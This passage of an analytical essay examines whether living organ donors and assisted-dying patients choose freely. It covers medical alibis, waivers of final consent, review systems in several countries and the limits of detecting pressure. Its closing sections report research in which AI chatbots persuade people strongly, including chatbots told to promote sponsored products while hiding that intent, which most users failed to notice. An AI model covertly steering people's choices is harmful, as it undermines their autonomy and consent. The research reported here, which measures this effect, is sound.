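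The excuse does not protect a donor from a relative who punishes any outcome other than a donation. An employer who wants a kidney may not care why his employee did not provide one. A determined family can also take the donor to another hospital. The excuse also becomes less credible with time. After six months of tests and a surgery date, a family will find it hard to believe that the donor is suddenly unsuitable, so the team should offer the excuse early and repeat the offer often.

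### Whether the excuse deceives the recipient

Doctors are not supposed to lie to patients, and the recipient is usually a patient of the same hospital, so inventing a heart murmur to excuse the donor usually means lying to a patient. An invented illness can also do harm. Relatives may worry that they have inherited it, and if the excuse is high blood pressure, the family may encourage the donor to get treatment and try again.

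A general statement that the donor is unsuitable avoids most of this. *Opting Out* (2013), an earlier summary of the work on consent forms, cites an American consensus group that would let teams offer donors a "non-falsified medical disclaimer". A team can truthfully describe a reluctant donor as unsuitable, because a person who does not want to donate is not a suitable donor.

The statement can still mislead, because most recipients will take "unsuitable" to mean that the tests found something, and the team knows and relies on this. Someone who thinks doctors should never knowingly create a false belief will object even though each word is accurate. The better defence is that the recipient has no claim to the reason. He needs to know that this kidney is unavailable so that he can look for another, but not whether his brother has a cyst or changed his mind. If he asks outright whether his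 brother backed out, the team should neither confirm nor deny it, and should refuse to answer as it would for any other donor.

Some donors dislike alibis too. Yu and colleagues report that 32% thought alibis were cowardly or a lie, 28% felt they could be honest, and 17% wanted to share the decision in their own words. These percentages probably cover only donors who did not want an alibi. Their objections are not a reason to withhold alibis from others, since a donor who can safely tell his brother the truth loses nothing by being offered one.

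### Donors who are still in two minds

Some potential donors have not made up their minds whether to donate or withdraw. Researchers usually measure this ambivalence with a questionnaire. In *Predictors of decision ambivalence*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2017) surveyed 263 people in Taiwan, with an average age of 31, whom a hospital was assessing as liver donors for their own parents. A son or daughter may be afraid of the operation and also want very much to go ahead.

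A high score does not prove that a donor is under pressure, and a donor who fears her family may score low because she denies having any doubts. The most useful question for identifying donors who want an excuse might be whether they would feel relieved or disappointed if the tests ruled them out. Donors can answer this without accusing anyone, and the team should remind those who would be relieved that it can rule them out.

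Clinics can also try to help donors settle their doubts. Mary Amanda Dew and colleagues ran a trial of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, with prospective donors who still had doubts. *Ambivalence*, a review about people who hesitate to join clinical trials, describes the method in four steps. The counsellor builds a relationship with the person, explores the direction of change, draws out the person's own reasons for changing, and helps to make a plan. The review recommends the method for reducing a patient's resistance to taking part.

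That aim is a problem if the "change" is an operation with no medical benefit for the donor. A counsellor who asks a hesitant woman mainly for her reasons to donate will hear sincere ones, and she may leave feeling much surer. But the counsellor has chosen which reasons she dwells on, which is close to the one-sided persuasion that can make a decision less voluntary. If the counsellor gives equal time to her reasons for refusing, and would be just as content if she withdrew, the same technique can help her find out what she wants.

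A fall in ambivalence is not enough to tell these two uses apart, since a donor can become certain because she has thought the decision through or because someone has persuaded her. A trial would have to count how many people withdrew in each group and ask the others, a year or more later, whether they wished they had. If counselling made donors surer and hardly any of them withdrew, it would be important to know who employed the counsellors. The university hospital in Essen was more cautious and suggested that donors decline if they were still undecided after two counselling sessions. Some recipients will have missed out on a kidney as a result, from a donor who only needed more time.

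### Stopping an assisted death

People can also stop an assisted death at any point, and the law makes stopping easier than starting. Oregon requires a patient to be capable when she makes a request, but she may rescind it at any time and in any manner, whatever her mental state. Stopping is still socially difficult, especially once the family has gathered to say goodbye.

An assessor could offer the patient something like a donor's medical excuse by telling the family only that the procedure will not go ahead. This would protect her less than it protects a donor, because assessors find few Canadian requests ineligible and the family may already know that she was approved. A postponement is more believable. A clinician can truthfully say that he is not ready to proceed today and let the family be annoyed with him, which gives the patient time to withdraw later and more quietly.

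The last confirmation protects a patient only if she can easily answer no. *Navigating MAiD with Persons with Dementia* (Office of the Chief Coroner, 2025) describes an Ontario woman in her late 80s who was due to die that day when a relative raised doubts about her diagnosis and her low mood. The provider asked whether she would prefer to delay. She clearly said she wanted to go ahead, and did. Her answer is better evidence of what she wanted because the provider had offered a delay, which is much easier to accept than a cancellation.

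Lemmens describes a weaker confirmation from the same set of cases. A woman in her 80s with advanced dementia had decided against MAID and moved into long-term care. Four months later, a family member made a new request, and an assessor approved her after a single meeting. On the day of the procedure, she seemed overwhelmed by the number of visitors, and some had to leave the room. The provider accepted her consent because she could repeat the question and squeeze the provider's hand. But she could have repeated the question without answering it, and the squeeze may have been a reflex or a wish for comfort. She might have wanted to die, but if she did not, it is hard to see how she could have made that known.

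### Waiving the last confirmation

Canada's waiver of final consent removes this last opportunity for some people on Track 1 who lose capacity before the chosen date. If a person who signed one still has capacity on the day, the clinician must still ask for her consent. If she has lost capacity, she can still stop the procedure by refusing or resisting through words, sounds or gestures, though involuntary responses to touch do not count.

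The main defence of waiving final consent is that requiring it can push people to die too soon. Audrey Parker, a Nova Scotia woman with terminal breast cancer, died in November 2018, earlier than she wanted, because she was afraid of losing the capacity to confirm her request. In an exchange on openparliament.ca, an opposition member objected that there was no consensus for a waiver, and a minister replied that the response to Parker's case had shown one. Public support does not make a waiver safe, but Parker's choice was a problem for voluntariness because she chose her date under pressure from the law.

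Coelho describes a case in which a waiver worked badly. An Ontario man with Alzheimer's disease had become more confused by the date set for his death, according to his wife. He did not recognise the provider, who therefore chose not to discuss anything with him and ended his life. The man may have had the death he had planned, but nobody gave him a chance to object. The Government of Ontario's *Checklist for MAiD providers* requires a provider who relies on a waiver to confirm that there was no evidence of resistance or refusal, but a provider who does not speak to the patient is unlikely to find any.

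Waivers can also cover long periods. Lemmens reports that another man with Alzheimer's disease signed one for a date three and a half years away, with a list of symptoms that should trigger the procedure sooner. He was still enjoying his life when he signed. Lemmens considers this effectively an advance request, which federal law did not allow. Less than a year later, during a break in the man's delirium, the provider judged that he had regained enough capacity to consent and recorded that the waiver was not used.

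A waiver also does not guarantee that people will wait. The Office of the Chief Coroner describes a man in his 80s with Alzheimer's disease who wanted MAID once he could no longer manage basic daily tasks or needed long-term care. He signed a waiver, but an assessor also warned him that he might lose capacity within six months and did not record clear grounds for the prediction. His caregiver later wondered whether he had died sooner than was consistent with his values, and a few members of the coroner's committee thought he had been at a relatively early stage. A few members also thought that waivers could benefit people with dementia, while acknowledging the ethical difficulties.

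A waiver is most dangerous when someone pressured the person into signing it, because she may no longer be able to explain this by the day of her planned death. Clinicians could reduce the risk by keeping the signing close to that day, asking again in private while she still has capacity, and always trying to speak with her on the day. The drawback of the last step is that a confused woman may say no because a stranger has frightened her, and lose the death she had carefully arranged. But clinicians can ask her again another day, whereas they cannot correct their mistake if they miss a real refusal.

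### Prescriptions that nobody takes

Patients in Oregon take the medication themselves, so they can withdraw by not taking it, without having to tell a doctor or send anyone away. Of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025, the Oregon Health Authority knew by late January 2026 that 358 (56%) had died from taking the medication and 100 (16%) had died of other causes without taking it. It did not know whether the other 179 (28%) had taken it, and 99 of those might still have been alive. The figures it first published for 2024 were almost the same, at 55%, 16% and 29%.

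The share of 2025 prescriptions that go unused could therefore be from 16% to 44%. Some people take the medication much later. Of those who died under the act in 2025, 42 had received their prescriptions in earlier years. Since 1997, 5,520 people have received prescriptions, and 67% of them are known to have died from taking the medication. The remaining third includes people who are still alive and people whose outcome nobody reported.

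These figures are good evidence that a prescription does not commit a patient to using it, but much weaker evidence that those who used it chose freely. Patients may leave the medication unused because having it was comfort enough, because they changed their minds, or because they died or became too ill to swallow before they were ready. The published totals do not separate these reasons. A patient whose daughter is pressing her to take the medication will not necessarily leave it unused. She can refuse privately by doing nothing only if nobody at home is waiting for her to act, and a daughter who knows about the prescription can ask every morning whether she will take it that day.

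## Review after the event and what the record can show

If a daughter presses her mother into taking the medication, a review after the death is the last chance to find out. The review may keep her doctor from missing the same signs in another patient, and doctors who expect a review may ask more questions beforehand. Reviewers can't speak to the patient, so they depend on the doctors' records and on anyone else they decide to ask.

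### Who reports and who reads

| | Who reports the death | Who reviews it | Routine contact with relatives | What can follow a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The doctor, through the municipal coroner | A doctor, a lawyer and an ethicist | No | Referral to prosecutors and the health inspectorate |
| Belgium | The doctor | A federal commission | No | Referral to the public prosecutor |
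| Oregon | Doctors and pharmacists | The Oregon Health Authority | No | Referral to the state medical board |
| Ontario | The practitioner who provided MAID | Nurses with a coroner's powers | Yes, after every death | Guidance, a notice, or a report to the professional regulator |

A Dutch file holds the doctor's own report, the consultant's report, parts of the medical record and any written request. A lawyer on the committees' staff reads it first. According to the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Jaarverslag 2025*, these lawyers thought 95.29% of reports in 2025 raised no questions, and committee members judged nearly all of those online, without a meeting. The committees always meet to discuss cases involving psychiatric suffering, advanced dementia or patients under 18, among others. The case of a woman with cancer whose son had arranged everything would probably be judged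 online unless somebody had written down a concern.

When a file is unclear, the committee can question the doctor or the consultant. In 2025, it asked for a written explanation in 18 cases and in 23 it invited doctors to explain themselves in person. Consultants do not always record whether they spoke with the patient alone, so some files lack this basic fact about voluntariness.

The committees found fault in seven cases in 2025. DutchNews' *Euthanasia cases rise 10%, more psychiatric-related deaths* (2025) reported six in 2024. The committees received 10,341 cases in 2025 but judged over 900 more than that because they were clearing a backlog, so they found fault in about one in 1,600 of the cases they judged. Five of the seven concerned the way the doctor carried out the procedure. In the sixth, a doctor sat in while the consultant interviewed a woman with Alzheimer's disease, and she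 looked questioningly at the doctor several times before answering. The committee could not rule out that the doctor's presence had influenced her.

The seventh case did fail the requirement of a voluntary request, but for a procedural reason. A psychiatrist who was to perform euthanasia relied on a second opinion from a close colleague, and the two avoided discussing the patient so that the colleague's opinion would stay independent. The committee decided that the psychiatrist had therefore never properly tested her own conclusions. The committees did not find in any of the seven cases that a relative had applied pressure.

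This does not mean botched procedures are more common than pressure. Reviewers can establish from the file whether a consultant was independent or a procedure went wrong, and the law requires them to do so. For voluntariness, they ask only whether the doctor could reasonably have been convinced that the request was voluntary. They also see only the deaths that doctors report. Agnes van der Heide and colleagues surveyed Dutch doctors anonymously about deaths in 2005 and estimated that doctors had reported about 80% of euthanasia and assisted suicide cases. In most of the unreported cases, the doctor had not thought of the act as ending a life.

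Belgium's Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia works from a form that the doctor fills in. It can ask the doctor for more information, and two-thirds of its members must agree before it refers a case to the public prosecutor. Genicot, who sat on the commission from 2007 to 2023, writes in *The conditional decriminalisation of euthanasia, a remarkable feature of Belgian law* that this had happened only once. In 2025, the commission reviewed 4,486 forms, referred no cases, and concluded that the requests had been voluntary and free of external pressure. But a doctor who has missed the pressure on a patient will report in good faith that there was none.

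In Oregon, the form that doctors complete after a death lists seven possible end-of-life concerns, including being a burden but not pressure from other people. A doctor who knew about such pressure and recorded it would be admitting to an unlawful prescription. The state's annual statistics therefore show who used the law and why, but do not show whether any request was voluntary.

### Mortier v. Belgium

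A doctor's own account is even weaker evidence if the doctor helps to judge it. The European Court of Human Rights' *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022) concerned a woman, G.T., who had had depression for about forty years and died by euthanasia in April 2012. Her doctor, whom the judgment calls Professor D., co-chaired the Belgian commission, which approved the case six days after receiving his form. Its members had seen only the part without names, and there was no sign that he had withdrawn or kept silent. He had written on the form that G.T.'s years of seeking euthanasia proved she was asking of her own free will, but her wish could also have lasted that long under constant pressure.

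Her son, Tom Mortier, learned of her death the next day. He complained to the prosecutor in 2014. The first investigation lasted about three years, apparently without any investigative steps. After he took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, the Belgian authorities opened a second investigation. A medical expert read the file and concluded that the request had been voluntary, noting that one of the psychiatrists had seen no sign of pressure from others. A Belgian court closed the case in December 2020.

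The Strasbourg court ruled that Belgium's review of G.T.'s euthanasia had violated the right to life, because the commission was not independent and the criminal investigation had taken too long. The commission lacked independence whether or not Professor D. had actually influenced his colleagues. The court found no violation in Belgium's rules for the period before euthanasia or in the handling of G.T.'s request. But since Belgium requires no outside approval before the death, the court held that the review afterwards must be particularly rigorous.

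The court suggested giving the commission more members than it needs for each case, so that nobody has to review their own cases. The commission replied that only an end to anonymous forms would solve the problem (Federale Controle- en Evaluatiecommissie Euthanasie, 2022). Anonymous forms ended in March 2024, according to Belga's *120 patients from abroad underwent euthanasia in Belgium in last 10 months*. *Amendments to the Belgian Law on Euthanasia* (2025) notes that Parliament changed the penalties for doctors at the same time, which may improve compliance but may also make some doctors less willing to provide euthanasia.

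The case also shows why involving relatives before a death can be risky. G.T. had told Professor D. that she was afraid of her son. Her doctors urged her several times to contact her children, and she worried that the doctors would postpone her death because she refused to call her son.

### Ontario's calls to relatives

Ontario contacts a relative or other representative in every case, but only after the death. In 2023, nurses at Ontario's Office of the Chief Coroner had no concerns about 3,861 of the 4,644 MAID deaths and investigated 315, about half of them because an accident or injury was involved. Relatives raised 83 concerns, mostly about issues like delays and poor communication, and the nurses settled 58 of them in the first call. None of the published categories covers pressure on the patient.

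Nurses can learn things from these calls that no doctor's form would contain. A daughter might mention that her father only began asking to die after her brother moved in. But the nurses contact one representative, usually a son or daughter, who may be the person who applied the pressure. It would help to call a second person, ideally a home nurse or a friend with nothing to gain.

The nurses look more closely at some deaths, including those of couples who die together, and have circulated guidance on voluntariness in these cases. This is sensible, since a wife with doubts may feel unable to disrupt her husband's plans. The Dutch committees counted 60 pairs in 2025, some of whom may have been siblings or a parent and child. The committees require a different consultant for each person.

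When Ontario's reviewers find a problem, they usually try to educate the practitioner. In 2023 they gave guidance after about 4% of deaths and sent emails about specific legal concerns after 6%, and these were apparently counted separately. They rarely reported anyone to a professional regulator and had never used the most serious of their five levels of response. Practitioners may be more candid if they expect advice rather than punishment, but advice may do little to change those who think the rules are too strict.

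The coroner also has an expert committee, which brought Mrs B's case to public attention. The Evangelical Fellowship of Canada's *Letter to ON Solicitor General on MAiD oversight* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the coroner's office was looking for new members "interested in supporting MAiD practice" and had dropped a reference to independent expert review. The Fellowship is an advocacy group that wants stronger oversight, but if the newspaper report is accurate, the committee may become less inclined to publish cases that embarrass practitioners.

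### What donors say years later

Most donors live for decades after the operation, so researchers can ask them whether they regret it. Very few say they do. In a 2018 study of 825 American kidney donors by Courtenay Holscher and colleagues, 2.1% expressed regret.

There is less evidence on whether donors who felt pressured do worse. The closest study is by Sheila Jowsey and colleagues, who reported in 2014 on 2,455 Americans who had given a kidney between 1963 and 2005. About 8% had symptoms of depression, similar to the 7% in a national survey. Donors who had felt morally obliged to give were somewhat more likely to have these symptoms (odds ratio 1.23). A slow recovery and financial strain were also associated with depression.

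Moral obligation is a poor measure of pressure, because a devoted father may feel obliged to donate even if nobody has urged him to. Donors also described their experience years later, and depression may have affected their memories. Only about a third of the 6,909 eligible donors took part, and those who resented the hospital or the recipient may have been the least likely to reply.

Regret is also an imperfect sign of pressure. A man who chose freely to donate a kidney may regret it because his sister's body rejected it, while a man whose parents forced him to donate may be glad years later that his sister is alive. To learn how pressured donors fare, researchers would need to ask about pressure before the operation and then follow the same people. Even in the large German survey by Suwelack and colleagues, only 24 donors reported feeling any pressure. In a group that small, doubling the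 rate of later depression from 8% to 16% would mean about four depressed donors instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What "no evidence of coercion" can mean

There is some evidence of coercion in requests for assisted dying. Canadian assessors turned down 45 people in 2024 because their requests did not seem voluntary, and the first practitioner to see Mrs B suspected undue influence. Supporters of assisted dying sometimes say that there is no such evidence, but it would be more defensible to say that there is no evidence that pressure is common among people who have an assisted death.

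The most often cited study is by Margaret Battin and colleagues, who in 2007 compared people who had an assisted death in Oregon and the Netherlands with the wider population. They looked at groups that might be at higher risk, including the poor, the uninsured, the less educated, disabled people, women, the elderly and ethnic minorities. Only people with AIDS had a heightened risk. This is good evidence against the fear that legalisation would lead mainly to the deaths of poor and marginalised people.

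Ilora Finlay and Rob George, palliative care doctors who oppose legalisation, replied in 2011 that vulnerability does not follow such categories. They argued that people of any class may ask to die because of their emotional state, their personality or their reaction to a loss. They also pointed out that older people in Oregon use the law most, though this is hard to interpret because older people are more likely to be dying.

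Their main objection seems right, and arithmetic supports it. Of the 400 people who died under Oregon's act in 2025, about half had at least a bachelor's degree. Suppose eight of the 400 had been under undue pressure and none of the eight had a degree. Without those eight, the proportion with a degree would have been about 51% instead of 50%. Nobody could detect pressure from a difference that small, even though the pressure would have affected one death in fifty. Group statistics can also hide the opposite error. If poor patients seldom have an assisted death, that may be because they cannot find a willing doctor.

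Case reviews look at individuals, so they could in principle do better. The formula for the British transplant regulator's refusals works here too, with N now the number of deaths reviewed, q the fraction that involved undue pressure and d the chance that reviewers would recognise such a case. The chance of finding none, e^(−Nqd), falls to 5% when Nqd is about 3. If reviewers find no cases, the 95% upper bound on q is therefore about

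3/(N·d)

The table shows what this means for 10,000 deaths in which reviewers found no undue pressure.

| Share of real cases reviewers would catch (d) | Upper bound on the number of cases | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 6 | 0.06% |
| 10% | 30 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 300 | 3% |

These are the largest numbers reasonably compatible with finding nothing, not estimates, and the true number could be zero in every row. Critics who point out that detection is weak have shown that pressure could be fairly common without anyone noticing, but they have not shown that it is common.

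The upper bound depends on d, the share of pressured cases that review detects, which nobody has measured. Where reviewers see only a file, d is probably low. A doctor who noticed the pressure should have refused the request, so most pressured requests that reach a reviewer are ones in which the doctor noticed nothing to record. Reviewers then have to rely on doubts that someone else recorded. If such a doubt exists in one pressured case in ten, and reviewers follow up half of those doubts, d is 5% and the upper bound is 60 pressured cases in 10,000. Calling relatives, or requiring a statement from every assessor who saw the patient, would raise d and make a clean record stronger evidence that pressure is rare.

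### Free requests that the safeguards blocked

Wrongful refusals are at least as hard to count. Belgium's commission reviews only completed cases. Ontario practitioners report refused requests to Health Canada, not to the coroner, so the nurses who examine every assisted death do not review refusals. The Dutch committees do not count refused requests either, and they acknowledge that doctors may refuse more requests than they grant.

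Ontario's figures for 2023 give a partial view. About 2% of those who died on Track 1, and nearly 8% of those on Track 2, had made an earlier request. Of the people with an earlier request, assessors had found 17% on Track 1 and 44% on Track 2 ineligible at the time. In total, assessors first refused and later approved roughly 20 people. Some may have been wrongly refused and suffered longer as a result. Others may have become eligible as their illness progressed, or may have been rightly refused the first time.

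Doctors attached to Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, a specialist centre in the Netherlands, reported 1,460 deaths in 2025, about one in seven of the country's reported euthanasia deaths. Many of their patients came because their own doctor found the request too complex or objected on principle. Without the centre, some of them would probably never have found a willing doctor. But the figure includes straightforward referrals, and it leaves out everyone who gave up or died after the first refusal.

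Voluntariness checks can come close to blocking a free request even when everyone acts carefully. The Dutch committees describe a woman in her eighties with severe physical illness who was also grieving for two people close to her. The consultant could not rule out that grief was impairing her decision, and advised that the doctor could not yet be convinced that the request was voluntary. An independent psychiatrist then saw her and concluded that her physical illnesses were the reason for her request, and the consultant changed his mind. She died about two weeks after seeing the psychiatrist. If she had been closer to death, or if no psychiatrist had been available, the same reasonable doubt could have prevented her from having the death she wanted.

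Even if assessors rarely make mistakes, a large share of refusals for lack of voluntariness could be mistaken. If Canadian assessors had wrongly judged one in a thousand voluntary requests to be involuntary in 2024, they would have mistakenly refused about 22 people, about half of the 45 they refused on this ground. The real number is unknown because nobody independent reviewed the refusals afterwards.

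A wrongful refusal does serious harm. A dying woman may spend her last weeks in the condition she had asked to avoid, after being told that her decision was not her own. Wrongly refusing a man as a donor may leave his wife on dialysis for years. These people have fewer ways to draw attention to the mistake than a family that suspects coercion. The patient is usually too ill to campaign, and the potential donor may go home without complaining.

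No system measures both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, because the people who were approved have died and nobody follows up the people who were refused. Health authorities could fill part of this gap by having an independent interviewer see a random sample of refused applicants soon after the decision. The interviewer could also see a random sample of approved patients in private before the death, without changing its date. An interviewer who discovered pressure would have to intervene, and patients would need to know this in advance, so some would still not disclose it.

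### Testing detection directly

Researchers could measure d more directly by staging cases in which they know whether the person is under pressure. Trained actors could play the patients or donors and their relatives. In half the cases, the script would include pressure, such as a son's threat to stop caring for his mother. In the other half, the mother would have the same illness and the son would be just as worried, but he would have made no threat. Researchers could record whether the assessor asked to see the patient alone, noticed the pressure, and delayed or refused the request.

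Doctors have accepted similar tests elsewhere. In 2005, Richard Kravitz and colleagues reported a study in which actors made 298 unannounced visits to 152 American primary care doctors to see how patients' requests affected antidepressant prescribing. No one appears to have published a comparable test of whether assessors in assisted dying or living donation notice undue pressure.

Testing assessors with actors posing as patients would be harder in assisted dying. An actor would need a convincing medical file and could not fake the physical signs of advanced cancer, so a video assessment might be more realistic than a home visit. Assessors would have to agree beforehand that one of their patients in the coming year might be an actor, and the actors' visits would take up time that dying people need. Donor advocates would be easier to test because their interviews involve no physical examination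 and donors are supposed to be healthy.

Review bodies would be even easier to test. Researchers could write realistic files in which both doctors had missed the pressure, include a few small clues, and mix them with real files. If a Dutch committee or an Ontario nurse asked further questions about 20 of 100 such files, that would give a rough value for d. The reviewers' questions about comparable files without pressure would show how often they raised false alarms.

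Staged cases would probably give an optimistic estimate of d. The scripts would contain only the kinds of pressure that researchers already know about, an actor has no real reason to be afraid of the son, and the assessors who volunteer may be better than their colleagues. Even an optimistic estimate would be much more useful than none.

Such a test would measure missed cases more easily than wrongful refusals. If assessors noticed the pressure in 20 of 40 staged cases, the true detection rate would probably be between 35% and 65%. But if they refused none of 40 voluntary requests, the true rate of wrongful refusal could still be as high as about 7%, which in Canada would mean more than 1,500 people a year. Showing that the rate was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 staged visits without a wrongful refusal. Going back to the people who were refused would be a more practical way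 to study wrongful refusals.

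## How AI systems obtain agreement

Influence by an AI system is easier to study than pressure from a son or a husband. Researchers would have to hire actors to test whether an assessor notices family pressure, but they can randomly assign thousands of people to a persuasive or a neutral chatbot and compare what each group agrees to afterwards. Most such experiments concern political opinions, petitions or other small choices. Medical trials involve real operations, but they mainly measure how well patients understand the procedure.

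### Chatbots that explain operations and take consent

Surgeons often leave the detailed consent conversation to a junior doctor. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) ask whether a chatbot could take it over. The chatbot would use a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. Their argument rests partly on the failings of current practice. In a survey they cite, nearly 90% of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology had taken consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. Patients also often sign on the morning of surgery, with little time to think. A chatbot could answer questions for weeks beforehand and would leave a complete transcript. Allen and colleagues conclude that it would probably do better than a junior doctor, although the surgeon would remain responsible for ensuring that the consent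 was valid.

The chatbot would not assess voluntariness. Junior doctors do not really assess it either, beyond asking whether the patient is willing, so the argument depends on the patient already deciding freely. In the article's sample conversation, a woman who has booked a sterilisation tells the chatbot that she is unsure about the operation but does not want to upset her partner. The chatbot replies that the decision is hers and mentions a counsellor, but it also suggests a thorough discussion with her partner, which is poor advice if the partner is the reason she booked the operation. A surgeon who read the transcript could ask her about the remark in private. But she receives a copy too, and her partner may read it or sit beside her while she types.

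People are somewhat wary of AI systems obtaining consent. Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, showed 376 people in the UK the same consent conversation about gallbladder surgery, but varied whether the patient had supposedly talked to the surgeon, a junior doctor or a chatbot. With the chatbot, 63% strongly agreed that the consent was valid, compared with 89% for the junior doctor and 86% for the surgeon. The chatbot scored lower even though its patient had two weeks to ask questions and the others had ten minutes on the morning of the operation. Participants only judged the patient's consent and did not have to give their own.

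Trials with patients have had encouraging results for understanding. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies found up to February 2025. In one randomised trial, patients who asked a chatbot about a heart examination understood the examination's risks better than patients who had the usual talk with a doctor. In another, doctors thought that men who had used ChatGPT before a vasectomy consultation understood more, and the men's consultations were about three minutes shorter. Patients who used ChatGPT before a knee replacement were less anxious and more satisfied. The review gives no results from these trials on whether patients felt pressured.

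A patient who was gently talked into surgery could have the same results. Lower anxiety may mean that the chatbot corrected a false fear, or that it made a real risk sound smaller. One study in the review found that AI-written leaflets about pain medicines had a more positive tone than the usual ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, another review, describes a Korean study of liver surgery in which AI editing made the text easier to read, but reviewers rated its description of the risks lower. The knee trial, *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, cannot show which happened because its results include only participants who completed the surgery, which leaves out anyone whom the conversation persuaded to refuse.

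Other studies have a similar emphasis. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) compared patients' preferences and satisfaction for hip replacement consultations with and without ChatGPT in Berlin. *Interactive Health Technology Tool for Kidney Living Donor Assessment* (Ortiz, Grasberger and colleagues, 2024) studied a digital tool that gives prospective kidney donors in Helsinki tailored information. The researchers wanted to know whether the tool improved the consent process, not whether an AI system could talk a donor into an operation.

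Developers can also try to build a chatbot that does not influence the decision. *RESPECT* (Giorgi, Ryan and Kim, 2026) describes one for people considering taking part in medical research. It is meant to decline questions whose answers might sway them, such as whether they should take part. It declined 97 of 100 questions it should not have answered, compared with 90 for an ordinary GPT model given the consent document. But it answered only 69% of 36 legitimate questions, while the ordinary model answered them all. The researchers have not yet tested it with prospective participants. Declining to give advice removes the most obvious influence, but a chatbot can still persuade people through its selection of facts, and facts seem to change opinions most.

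### How strongly AI systems persuade

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points more than the control condition did.

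A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than how developers trained and instructed it. Training with ten times more computing power increased opinion change by about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and sent the participant that reply. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

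*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary volunteers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best could win £1,000.

| Human persuader | Change in opinion, in points | Further change achieved by AI |
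|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accuracy did not explain why people were convinced. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false, and false claims left them feeling as well informed as true ones.

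This weakens one of the usual checks on consent. Assessors normally accept that a donor understands the operation if she can explain it in her own words. If she learned about it from a persuasive AI system, her explanation might be fluent but contain several errors, or be accurate but leave out the reasons to refuse. An assessor who knows the operation well would catch the errors more easily than the omissions.

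### How much of the effect remains

Most of the effect gradually fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first 2025 experiment again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the change remained. In a follow-up to the 2026 experiments that they had not registered in advance, the researchers asked 2,782 people for their opinions again after five to ten months. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of the original, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

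Neither study measured how much of the effect remained after 15 days, the original wait between two requests under Oregon's law, but the results allow a rough estimate. If 39% remains after 30 days and the effect fades at a constant rate, about 62% (the square root of 0.39) would remain after 15 days. If it fades faster at first, as the later follow-up suggests, less would remain, but at least 39%. By the same reasoning, between 14% and 31% would remain after Canada's 90 days. These ranges are only a guide because the two studies used different models and issues.

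An average also doesn't show how much individuals differ, which matters for a second request. If everyone drifts most of the way back to their first opinion, most people may change their answer. The average falls by the same amount if a minority stays fully convinced and the rest revert completely, but that minority will say yes again however long the wait.

These follow-ups came after short conversations, but an AI system could talk to someone every day of a waiting period. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. *Talk2AI* (2026) offers data that could help answer it, from 770 Italian adults who had persuasive conversations with AI systems in four waves. Until someone measures this, evidence that the effect fades after a single conversation is weak evidence that it would fade while the conversations continued.

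### Whether people notice the influence

An interviewer who asks about pressure relies on the person having noticed it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep, without being told that the researchers had marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of those who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one. The share rose to 61.2% among people who used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, but only 22.3% of participants reported noticing any bias.

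When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intention, it persuaded fewer people, but even fewer noticed any bias (14.6%). Of these participants, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, 18 percentage points more than with the search page. When the chatbot gave a warning at the start and labeled each promoted book "Sponsored", 55.5% chose one, which was not significantly different from the result without a label.

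The participants also mostly stood by their choices. They could exchange the book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five points, from between 30% and 39%. Some people probably liked the book they had chosen, but the result also suggests that telling people about the influence afterwards and asking whether they still agree will not undo much of it.

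People can notice that an AI system is influencing them and still be influenced. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants could tell that an AI system was using personal information to influence them, yet they still changed their rankings. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries often affected people who had marked the summaries as unhelpful. A donor might therefore sincerely tell an interviewer that she was skeptical of a chatbot's advice, even though it influenced her decision.

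A transcript could help where the person's own account fails. *Augmenting research consent* points out that human consent conversations mostly go unrecorded, whereas reviewers could search an AI system's replies for inaccurate or manipulative content. They would be more likely to find a threat than a one-sided selection of facts, since each fact may be true. To judge the selection, they would also need to know what the system left out.

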